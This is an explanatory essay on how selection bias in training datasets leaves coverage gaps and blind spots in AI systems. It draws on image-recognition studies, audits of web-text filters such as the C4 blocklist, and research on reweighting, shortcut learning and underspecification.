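# Selection bias in datasets and the blind spots it leaves in AI systems

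## The argument and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model is a program that learns to do a task from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Somebody still has to gather the examples, and every collection leaves something out. Kate Saenko, a computer-vision researcher at Boston University, encountered this problem as a doctoral student, when she wanted a mobile robot to recognise everyday things such as a cup of coffee. She told Sanjay Arora in *When good models go bad*, an interview for the Red Hat Research Quarterly, that she had trained a recogniser on product photographs from Amazon.com. It worked far better on those photographs than on pictures from the robot's camera in the lab, where it failed "in a pretty dramatic way".

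Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) measured the problem in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*. They collected images of 31 kinds of office object, such as mugs, staplers and desk chairs, from three sources: Amazon's shop pages, a good digital camera, and a cheap webcam like those on many robots of the time. Their simplest classifier gave each new image the label of the most similar training image. When trained on Amazon photographs, it named the right category for 33% of the Amazon test photographs but only 3% of the webcam images, about what random guessing would give. The accuracy of two other classifiers fell from 54% to 20% and from 61% to 19% when they were moved from one image source to another.

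The team also trained on three webcam images per category instead of twenty Amazon photographs, and the score on webcam images rose to 43%. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the webcam collection shows only five different objects per category. A test image could easily show the same mug as a training image.

Those methods are long out of date, so the percentages don't predict how a present-day model would perform. *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild* (2017) returned to the question with deep neural networks, which by then dominated image recognition. It compared networks trained on web images with networks trained on laboratory images, which look more like a robot's view. The web-trained networks did better on a robot's own pictures, apparently because the web images showed far more different objects (some categories in the laboratory set had only three). Even so, off-the-shelf networks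 did not perform satisfactorily. The look of the shop photographs is therefore too simple an explanation for Saenko's trouble, because the variety of objects in the training images also mattered, sometimes more than the images' resemblance to what the robot sees.

### The terms

The examples a model learns from are its *training data*. In Saenko's case, each example was a photograph labelled with the name of the object in it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match those names as closely as possible. A model could do well at this by memorising, so developers keep some examples out of training and score the model on this *held-out test set*, which usually comes from the same collection as the training data. The 33% above is a score on such a test set.

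A *benchmark* is a shared test on which different teams compare their models. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) write that a benchmark meant to stand for a practical use needs a dataset sufficiently representative of what the system will meet in that use. When the dataset is not representative, there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The move from Amazon's photographs to the robot's camera was a distribution shift. A held-out test set from the original collection could not have revealed it, because the test photographs came from the same shop pages as the training photographs.

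Whether a dataset is representative depends on the *population*, meaning all the situations in which a model will be used, each weighted by how often it occurs. The population changes with the use, so Amazon's photographs may be an excellent sample for a program that sorts Amazon's catalogue but a terrible one for a robot in an office. Because the weighting ignores harm, a rare situation in which an error would kill someone adds very little to a population average.

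A dataset has *selection bias* when it differs from the population because of how its examples came to be included. (Statisticians often call this sampling bias and use "selection bias" for a wider range of problems.) Selection bias is one of several causes of distribution shift. Another is change in the world after data collection stops, such as when a manufacturer brings out a mug in a new shape.

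A *coverage gap* is a part of the population for which the training data hold few examples or none. A *blind spot* is a kind of input on which a model fails systematically without its developers knowing. People often confuse the two, which leads to errors in the argument. A coverage gap becomes a blind spot only if the model fails there and nobody knows, and a model may cope well with inputs unlike any it has seen. Saenko's Amazon photographs had a coverage gap because they lacked objects on real desks, in poor light and from odd angles. The model's failure on such objects was a blind spot until she pointed the robot's camera at some of them. It then became a known failure, though the model had not changed. A blind spot can also arise without a coverage gap, for instance when the training data contain plenty of examples but the labels are wrong.

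Models give little help in telling the two apart. Saenko told Arora that researchers don't have a very good way to know when a model is looking at something outside its training data. A robot that has never seen a water bottle may call it a flower vase, when it would be more useful to report that the category is new.

The argument below concerns bias in the sense of poor coverage of the world, which Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, distinguish from social and stereotypical bias. Their example is a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but covers almost nothing of the world. The two kinds overlap when the missing examples are people, as with the shortage of darker-skinned faces that Paullada and colleagues report in well-known face datasets. But data can contain a stereotype about a group even when examples of that group are not missing.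 The same survey describes a collection of online comments in which words for queer identities appeared disproportionately often in text labeled "toxic".

### The argument in four steps

1. Each dataset samples only part of the world. That something is missing is a matter of logic, since a finite collection cannot hold every situation. That the missing part is large, and follows from how the collectors worked, is an empirical claim.
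2. Developers improve what the datasets measure. This is empirical, a claim about how people and companies behave.
3. What no dataset contains exerts no pressure on the model. As a claim about direct pressure this is logical. Whether training on other examples improves the model there anyway, as a side effect, is empirical.
4. So the remaining failures gather where nobody has looked. This follows only with a further empirical premise, that gains on the covered part of the population do not carry over in equal measure to the rest.

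Saenko supports the first step by arguing that the visual world varies in too many ways at once. A pedestrian detector may learn from 5,000 or 10,000 images, while lighting, season, clothing and crowd size all vary independently. Ten such factors with five settings each already make nearly ten million combinations. She concludes that every finite dataset is biased, but under the definitions above this goes slightly too far. A finite sample drawn at random from the population would also miss nearly all those combinations, but each one it missed would tend to be rare, and a test set drawn the same way would give an unbiased estimate of performance in use. Selection bias is worse because it can remove common things, such as cluttered desks, which are common in offices but rare on Amazon.

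Some direct evidence shows that collections differ in patterned ways. Liu and He, repeating a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, trained a network to identify which of three very large image collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they drew all the "datasets" at random from a single collection, the task quickly became intractable, as expected if there is no pattern to find. This establishes that the collections differ, but not that the differences would make a model fail at something useful.

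The evidence for the second step is mostly about research habits. In *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, Koch (2023) summarizes a study of benchmark use across 43,140 AI papers from 2015 to 2020 and describes benchmarks as the way researchers coordinate around shared problems and measure progress. Raji, Bender and colleagues go further in a position paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that researchers treat success on a small set of influential benchmarks as progress towards flexible, general systems.

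Ilya Sutskever, founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made a newer version of the same claim in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why language models do very well on hard tests but, when a user asks them to fix a bug, replace it with a second bug and later bring back the first. He suggested that the cause may lie in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises chosen tasks and receives a reward for success. He thinks the people who choose these tasks "take inspiration from the evals", meaning the tests on which the company wants its next model to look good. He presents this tentatively, as a possible explanation based partly on what he hears about other companies.

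The third step is easiest to see in the quantity that training reduces. In the standard set-up this is the loss, an average of the model's errors over its n training examples:

loss = (1/n) × (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example n)

An input that is not among the n examples contributes no term to the loss. Two models that agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on other inputs, and nothing in the formula favours the better one. Developers often add a term that favours simpler models, but that term contains no information about the missing inputs either. However, a model uses the same parameters for every input, so each adjustment to fit the training examples also changes its answers on the missing inputs, and may improve them.

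Some invented figures show what the fourth step requires. In this example, 95% of a population resembles something in the training data and 5% falls in a coverage gap. A model errs on 10% of the covered part and 60% of the gap, so its overall error rate is 12.5%, and the gap accounts for about a quarter of all errors. Developers then reduce the error rate on the covered part to 1%, while the gap's error rate stays at 60%. Overall error falls to about 4%, but the gap now accounts for about three quarters of the remaining errors. A held-out test set with the same coverage gap would show accuracy rising from 90% to 99%. If the same work had also cut the gap's error rate tenfold, to 6%, the gap's share of errors would have stayed at about a quarter. The argument therefore requires models to improve unevenly, but not to get worse at anything.

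The argument also depends on developers not learning about the gap some other way. If users keep complaining about the gap, it will not stay a blind spot for long.

### An early statement of the worry

Paullada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They warn that fixes focused on making datasets more representative or more challenging might leave the field "trapped in a game of dataset whack-a-mole rather than making progress" as long as researchers define progress largely by performance on datasets. The journal version, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), instead refers to "the Sisyphean task of finding and fixing dataset flaws".

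One case in the survey fits the image well. Researchers had rearranged a dataset of questions about pictures to stop models from exploiting its regularities, but the new version turned out to be easy to "solve" with randomly generated answers. This is only one case, however, and the survey, which reviews other people's work, doesn't measure how often repairs fail in this way. Its argument also differs somewhat from the four-step argument. Much of it concerns consent, the working conditions of the people who label data, and tasks it describes as pseudoscientific, and it never claims that failures collect in unexamined regions. It does include the second step, and it suggests that patching datasets one flaw at a time will not end.

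A model that understands its task would no longer have the blind spots that selection bias leaves. Here, a model *understands* a task when it gives right answers across the population for reasons that hold outside the sample. A high score on the sample doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are right across the population or that its reasons hold outside the sample.

*iCub World* (2013), a paper on robot vision, reports an experiment that suggests why the part about reasons is needed. The researchers picked ten images per category on which their classifiers averaged 99.0%, separated each object from its surroundings by hand, and showed the classifiers only the background. Mean accuracy was still 68.0%, though it would probably be lower on ordinary images, since these were ones the classifiers already got right. The background here is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer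 in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Paullada and colleagues distinguish between defining a task by a description, such as "name the object in the picture", and defining it by the list of pictures and labels in a dataset. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can match the labels in the list without performing the task as described.

Two objections to the argument are serious. The first is that a model that improves on one dataset often improves on others, including ones its developers never aimed at. If that holds widely enough, the extra premise in the fourth step is false. The second is that a model trained on nearly everything may have few gaps left that matter. Sutskever points out that in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, nobody had to agonise over which data to use, because the answer was "everything". *Simultaneous Deep Transfer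 Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman, Saenko and colleagues, 2015) cited reports that large-scale training "reduces, but does not remove, dataset bias", though the training sets behind those reports were far narrower than the web-scale collections that came later.

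## How collecting data leaves parts of the world out

The first step of the argument makes an empirical claim, that the part of the world missing from a dataset is large and follows from how the collectors worked. Some notation helps in testing it. Describe every situation in the population by an input x, such as a photograph, and its correct label y, such as "mug". Let s equal 1 if the pair enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. Selection is then the probability P(s = 1 | x, y), the chance that an example with input x and label y gets in. Bayes' rule connects the dataset to the population:

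share of (x, y) in the dataset = share of (x, y) in the population × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

P(s = 1) is the average chance of inclusion over the population. In a large dataset, a kind of example with twice that chance takes up about twice its real share, and a kind with no chance of inclusion is absent.

*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) sorts selection by what the chance of inclusion depends on:

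- *Inclusion at random*: P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1). Every example has the same chance, so a large dataset is a scaled-down copy of the population.
- *Inclusion that depends on x*: P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x). A shop's website, for instance, has many photographs with plain backgrounds and few with cluttered ones.
- *Inclusion that depends on y*: P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | y). A hospital archive might keep scans of tumours more often than scans of healthy tissue.

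Inclusion can also depend on x and y together, which is the hardest pattern to correct.

When an example's inclusion in a dataset depends only on its input x, some inputs appear too often and others too seldom, but the labels for any given input stay in their true proportions. If inclusion depends on the label y, those proportions are distorted too. Suppose that half of all patients whose scan shows a certain shadow have a tumour. If a hospital archives the scans of 80% of the patients with a tumour but only 20% of those without, then 80% of the archived scans with that shadow come from patients with a tumour. A model that learned the archive perfectly would estimate these patients' risk of a tumour at 80% instead of 50%.

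Reweighting can correct for inputs that are rarely collected, but not for those that are never collected. A common correction for selection on x multiplies each example's error by P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), so an input with a tenth of the average chance of being collected counts ten times. This restores the population's proportions on average, but the result becomes unreliable when a few examples represent a large part of the population. When the chance is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no example to apply it to. Collecting more data in the same way also helps only with rare inputs. Ten times as many shop photographs would include about ten times as many odd camera angles, if the shop uses any, but still no picture of the desk in Saenko's lab.

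Even a perfectly random sample can leave a coverage gap. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a model will probably be less reliable for that group even when the sample is representative. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain about 50 members of the group. A sample of a million would contain about 50,000, which may well be enough because the absolute number matters. If the sample can't grow, the collectors can deliberately introduce selection bias by including the group at a higher rate than its share of the population.

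### Where examples drop out

The choice of data source comes first and can exclude the most. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data gathered through smartphone apps, which can miss older and poorer people because they are less likely to own a smartphone. They also report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a labelled collection used very widely to train image recognition systems, come from the United States. Most of the rest come from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe, while 1% come from China and 2.1% from India.

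Collectors then have to find pictures within the source, usually by typing a keyword into a search engine. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, which reported the 2011 experiment that Liu and He repeated, Torralba and Efros warn that such searches return only particular types of image. They found that the most characteristic cars in ImageNet, whose makers gathered its images through search engines, were racing cars. They don't trace this to the search terms, but a search engine is unlikely to rank a picture of an ordinary parked saloon highly. They suggest combining results from several search engines in several countries, or starting with a large collection of unlabelled images and paying people to label them.

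Photographers' habits also limit what a dataset shows. They tend to put the object in the middle of the picture, and when Torralba and Efros searched Google's images for "mug", nearly all the mugs had the handle on the right. A robot that approaches the same mug from the other side of a desk will see the handle on the left. Developers can easily fix this particular gap by adding a mirror image of every photograph, although this also reverses any writing on the mugs.

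The choice of categories matters because people categorise the same things differently. One labeller writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", or "painting" where another writes "picture". A model trained on the first labeller's labels will seem to make mistakes on images labelled by the second, even if it recognises what they show. Something that fits none of the categories is very unlikely to appear in the dataset labelled as what it is.

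To learn what a car is, a model also needs pictures without cars, which Torralba and Efros call the *negative set*. Collectors can sample only a tiny part of everything that is not a car, so they may leave out things that a model is likely to mistake for one.

To measure this, the two researchers trained a separate car detector on each of six image collections. They tested each detector on cars from its own collection, first against non-cars from that collection and then against the same number of non-cars drawn from all six. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks real cars above everything else. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for the collection called SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL VOC. Person detectors lost 15% to 22% of their score on the same three collections. The first test had overstated how good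 these detectors were because each collection lacked some of the non-cars or non-people that could confuse them.

The other three collections gave different results. ImageNet's car detector scored slightly higher against the pooled counter-examples (65.2, up from 60.5), which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's own negative set. The score stayed at 97.7 on Caltech-101 and fell only from 74.5 to 70.0 on MSRC, which they think is because both collections are too easy. A poor negative set is therefore common but avoidable. The test was small, with ten real cars in each run.

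Missing counter-examples can also produce a shortcut. Torralba and Efros imagine a dataset in which every boat is on water. A model could find the boats by detecting the water, unless the images without boats include plenty of rivers, lakes and seas. They didn't test this, and said that testing for it in general would take a huge number of labelled images.

In medicine, lending and policing, a label often exists only because somebody acted. Suresh and Guttag mention medical data that cover only the patients whom doctors considered ill enough for further screening. The hospital may hold basic records (x) for everyone, but it knows the diagnosis (y) only for those it screened. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) formally distinguishes a mild version of this problem from a severe one. In the mild version, the doctors based their decisions only on the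 records. Screened and unscreened patients with the same record are then equally likely to be ill, so the available diagnoses are a fair guide to the missing ones. In the severe version, the doctors also reacted to something nobody wrote down, such as how grey a patient looked. Screened patients are then more likely to be ill than unscreened patients with identical records, so inclusion depends on y even when x is known. The data alone can't show which version applies, because telling them apart would require the missing diagnoses.

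### Name That Dataset

These cases are mostly single observations. To test whether such choices leave a recognisable mark on a whole collection, Torralba and Efros devised a game called *Name That Dataset*, in which the player guesses which dataset an image came from.

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" examines twelve image collections, most of them intended to be as varied as possible. Several were also meant to correct an earlier dataset. Caltech-101, for example, used pictures from the internet, partly in reaction to collections of professional photographs. Caltech-101 showed single objects in the middle of the frame, so LabelMe's makers wanted complex scenes.

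The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 random images from each collection and tested it on 300 others from each, repeating the test 20 times. The best version identified the right collection for 39% of the images, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

Much of that success can be explained by intended differences between the collections, since some were meant to show cities and others countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the game using only cars cropped from the images in five collections. The classifier identified the correct collection for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. Cars from Caltech-101 were mostly shown from the side, those from PASCAL VOC from unusual angles, and those from LabelMe often behind small objects. The collectors had all wanted pictures of cars, but they had sampled different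 parts of the population of cars.

Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections, but Liu and He found that a network could still tell which collection an image came from. They used three newer collections: YFCC, 100 million photographs from the sharing site Flickr; CC, 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. They trained the network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each, and it identified the right collection 84.7% of the time. Better networks account for part of the rise since 2011, so the two scores don't show that datasets have become more biased.

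The differences between the collections have something to do with what the pictures show, and not only with trivial features such as the way each website compresses its files. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, where fine traces of compression should be gone, the network named the correct dataset 68.4% of the time. They also trained a network only to name datasets, then tested whether what it had learned could be used to recognise the objects in ImageNet. Its accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random settings and 68% or more for ordinary methods of learning from unlabelled images.

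A control experiment tested whether a powerful network can tell any two sets of images apart, using three "datasets" drawn at random from YFCC alone. When the sets were small enough, the network memorised which set each image belonged to and scored 100% on its training images, but it was right only about 33% of the time on new images, no better than guessing. The 84.7% accuracy therefore depends on real differences between the three original collections.

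Liu and He also ran the game on all twenty possible sets of three from six collections. Accuracy was above 80% for sixteen sets. For the other four, it ranged from 62.8% to 72.1%, and these were the only sets that included both DataComp and LAION, which are both drawn from Common Crawl. This is what one would expect if much of what distinguishes a collection comes from its source.

The game shows that image collections differ systematically, but these differences need not make a model fail. When 20 researchers played Liu and He's version, their accuracy averaged 45.4%, and several recognized DataComp images by their white backgrounds. That clue helps identify the dataset, but a model may still learn what a kettle is from pictures of kettles on white backgrounds. Liu and He say that the form of the bias the network detects remains largely unclear.

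The game also can't detect what all the datasets lack. If nobody photographs the inside of a drain, that view is missing from every dataset, and its absence can't help anyone tell the datasets apart. A direct measurement would compare a dataset with the visual world, but Torralba and Efros note that the visual world would have to be represented by another dataset, which could be biased too. Both teams also tested models across datasets and found that they did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, which is better evidence of failure than the game's results.

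### What filters remove from text

People who collect text for language models can gather much of the public web, so their choice of search keywords hardly matters. They select text mainly by deleting most of what they gather. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which was used to train the language model T5 and several later ones. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without some of its filters to see what the filters had removed.

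C4 began as one month's copy of the web from Common Crawl, which contained 1.1 billion pages in English. Simple rules removed pages with fewer than five sentences, lines without closing punctuation and similar text, leaving 395 million pages. A *blocklist* then deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. That left 365 million pages. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but about 21% of the words, so the deleted pages must have been much longer than average. In the formula, a page with a listed word had an inclusion probability of zero, however the word was used.

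The list was meant to remove offensive and sexual material. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by topic and found that the clusters of largely sexual pages held only 31% of them. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law and politics. Of the pages that mentioned people's identities, those that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. The team read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of that small sample was therefore material the list was meant to remove, but the list also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

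The blocklist also removed some dialects of English more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate each page's dialect from its words. They found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English typical of Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English typical of white Americans. In the finished corpus, 0.07% of the pages were in African American English.

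The blocklist reduced that tiny share, but most of the gap came from the source and the earlier cleaning. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same program to C4 without the blocklist and found African American English in only 0.11% of pages. They also suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, since transcripts of everyday speech do fairly well with most filters but are scarce online.

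Deas and colleagues also looked beyond C4 and found that the share of African American English in twelve open collections of training text ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. The share was lower still, 0.0009%, in a collection restricted to educational pages, which they treated as a baseline. They then ran 16 newer filters on web pages in African American English and in the English of white Americans. Most of these filters use a trained model to score each page for its language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to keep pages in the English of white Americans.

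These figures have a serious weakness, because the program used to identify African American English was often wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample of the C4 pages it had labelled as the dialect. Even in the best range of the program's scores, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the pages, and where the program was most confident, they found them in 23.0%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of the dialect is therefore probably even lower than reported, unless the program also misses many genuine pages. The comparison of filters is less reliable, because it used pages the program had scored highly. Some of the 13 filters may have been rejecting lists of keywords, as a quality filter should. The 42% figure from Dodge and colleagues depends on the same program and deserves the same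 caution.

The surviving examples of the dialect may be poor ones, which a count of them would not show. The native speakers agreed that some of the C4 pages contained features of the dialect, but they thought 51% of those pages were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their advertising. About 12% of the pages that the program had picked out overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. The blocklist also changed the grammar of the remaining text. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common feature before the blocklist was applied and far less common afterward.

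Whether filters remove one group more than another depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified people named in samples of web text from 2024 and compared seven filters. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Part of this difference is intended, because the occupation that it and similar filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a chosen set of good ones, can sound more neutral than blocklists, but they removed far more text and affected men more. One that used pages linked from the discussion site Reddit as its model removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

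A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examines sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. Among these, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Because the percentages cover only flagged sentences, they mainly show which filter did the flagging. The chance that an ordinary sentence about a transgender person gets flagged is certainly much lower than 76.8%, and the percentages don't show how it compares with the chance for other sentences. Another of the filters, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones.

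The same team asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The team deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong in general. One widely used toxicity filter flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape off a little skin to examine a wart. A filter that flags plain descriptions of the body will remove some medical text, even though nobody chose to exclude medicine.

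C4 explicitly excludes other languages, keeping a page only if a language-detection program gave at least a 99% probability that it was in English. This creates a coverage gap only if the model will be used with other languages. But the threshold can exclude some English too, and Deas and colleagues found that language filters were among those that gave lower scores to African American English. English text on the web also comes unevenly from the people who speak it. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where text comes from, since a newspaper in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times between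 the United States and Nigeria.

These audits measure training text, but none compares models trained with and without the missing pages. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a direct consequence of the deletions. This prediction is plausible, but their audit didn't test it.

Researchers can also carry out such audits only when developers publish their data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers did not release their filtering programs, and that recent reports tended to disclose less. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, has one short paragraph on removing harmful text. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so their figures describe the open collections and may not hold for the models that most people use.

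## What a model does where it has no examples

An audit can show that a dataset lacks certain photographs or pages, but not how a model trained on it will respond to them. The model will give some answer, because it computes one for any input in the right format, but the training data alone don't determine what that answer is.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from epidemic forecasting. It uses a standard model in which two numbers govern the spread of a disease: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate β − 1/D, but not β or D separately.

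Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of β = 0.7 and an infectious period of D = 2 days fit this rate (0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2), but so do β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2). At the peak, about 4.5% of the population has the disease with the first pair of values, compared with about 30% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value for D, which was not based on any information about the disease.

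Every learning method builds assumptions into its model, for example through the design of a neural network. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual name for all these assumptions together, *inductive bias*, which is unrelated to selection bias. When many functions fit the training examples equally well, the inductive bias determines which one the model learns.

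Researchers sometimes know how a model will behave where it has no examples. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a small ReLU network quickly approach straight lines outside the range of the training data. Suppose such a network learns to square numbers between −10 and 10. If its line continues at the slope the curve has at 10, the network will give the square of 20 as 300 instead of 400. The same tendency would give good answers far outside the range if the relationship it learned were a straight line throughout. Examples between −10 and 10 can't show whether the curve continues beyond that range.

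### What reweighting can mend

Many real gaps contain a few examples. Suresh and Guttag cite a test of a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains some Indian pictures but not many. For several categories, such as "bridegroom", it did worse on images from India and Pakistan than on images from North America and Western Europe. Reweighting is the natural remedy for a gap of this kind. It is also called *importance weighting*, and in terms of frequencies the weight described earlier is:

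weight = frequency in the population / frequency in the training data

If a group makes up 5% of use but only 0.1% of 10,000 training examples, the dataset contains 10 examples of it. Giving each one a weight of 5 / 0.1 = 50 makes them count as much in the loss as 500 unweighted examples, which restores the group's 5% share. But the examples still show only ten situations. If they are all photographs of the same mug, the weight makes that mug fifty times as important and adds no information about other mugs. A wrong label on one of them also does about fifty times the usual damage.

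A group with no examples at all has no defined weight, like any input that is never collected.

Reweighting can also fail when there are plenty of examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. They varied the weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights made a clear difference, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of new pictures that a network labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% is probably a little high because it compares majority votes among nine networks for each weighting. The weights' effect also faded when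 the researchers trained a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The likely reason is that weights matter only when a model has to trade one error against another. A straight line fitted to curved data must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so even an error multiplied by fifty stays close to zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the influence of the weights fades.

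Byrd and Lipton recovered some of the effect by adding a penalty on large parameters. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to any group's share of the population. They weighted whole categories, so their results don't directly cover a small group within a category, although the same reasoning should apply.

Reweighting can correct for a group's underrepresentation if the dataset has some examples of the group, those examples show most of its variety, and the training method lets the weights affect the final model. If the dataset has no examples of the group, developers must either find some or rely on the model's inductive bias.

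### How a shortcut forms

Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of a shortcut. They trained a network on images that each showed a star or a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right.

At least three rules separate the stars from the moons in these images. One uses shape, another counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and a third uses position. All three fit the training examples, so the loss does not favor the one people have in mind. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, and a developer with only those images would have thought the task solved. When position no longer matched shape, the network did no better than guessing.

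The network in this experiment had a separate connection for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A *convolutional* network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, could not have used position this way, though it might still have counted white pixels. Networks with different designs can therefore learn different rules from the same images.

Photographs of cows can contain the same kind of shortcut. If most of the cows in the training data stand on grass, a network can identify most of them by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside "herd of grazing sheep". Even a random sample of cow photographs would contain this shortcut, because most cows stand on grass, so selection bias need not be the cause. A large random sample would also include some cows elsewhere.

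A shortcut can also be a real property of the object. Image networks rely strongly on texture and may call a cat an elephant if someone edits the picture to give the cat an elephant's skin. Elephants do have that texture, but the network identifies them almost entirely by it.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting far more data does not remove such opportunities, because large collections have systematic patterns too. Their article is mainly a review, and they did not test this claim on the web-scale collections that came later.

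### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues show that two networks trained in the same way can fail in different ways, so a dataset does not always lead every network to the same shortcut. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on a held-out test set but behave differently elsewhere.

To look for this, they trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training, such as the parameters' starting values. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal test scores, then gave them *stress tests*, inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a way that matters in practice.

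Their main experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of images. For one set of stress tests, they damaged the ImageNet test pictures, for example by blurring them. Another stress test used ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation among the copies in brackets.

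| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. On pixelated pictures, a copy two standard deviations above the average would be right almost ten percentage points more often than one two standard deviations below. Scores on ordinary pictures were only weakly related to scores on pixelated ones, so the ordinary test gave little help in identifying the copies that handled pixelation better.

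However, these differences are small compared with the losses that all the copies share. Every ResNet-50 copy, whatever its seed, lost more than half its accuracy when the pictures were pixelated. Underspecification therefore explains why one copy fails more than another, but most of the failure must come from what they have in common, such as the training data and the network's design.

Models with similar average accuracy can also make different mistakes. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 50.9% of ObjectNet's pictures and 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the same categories. Some of this increase is unavoidable because models that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

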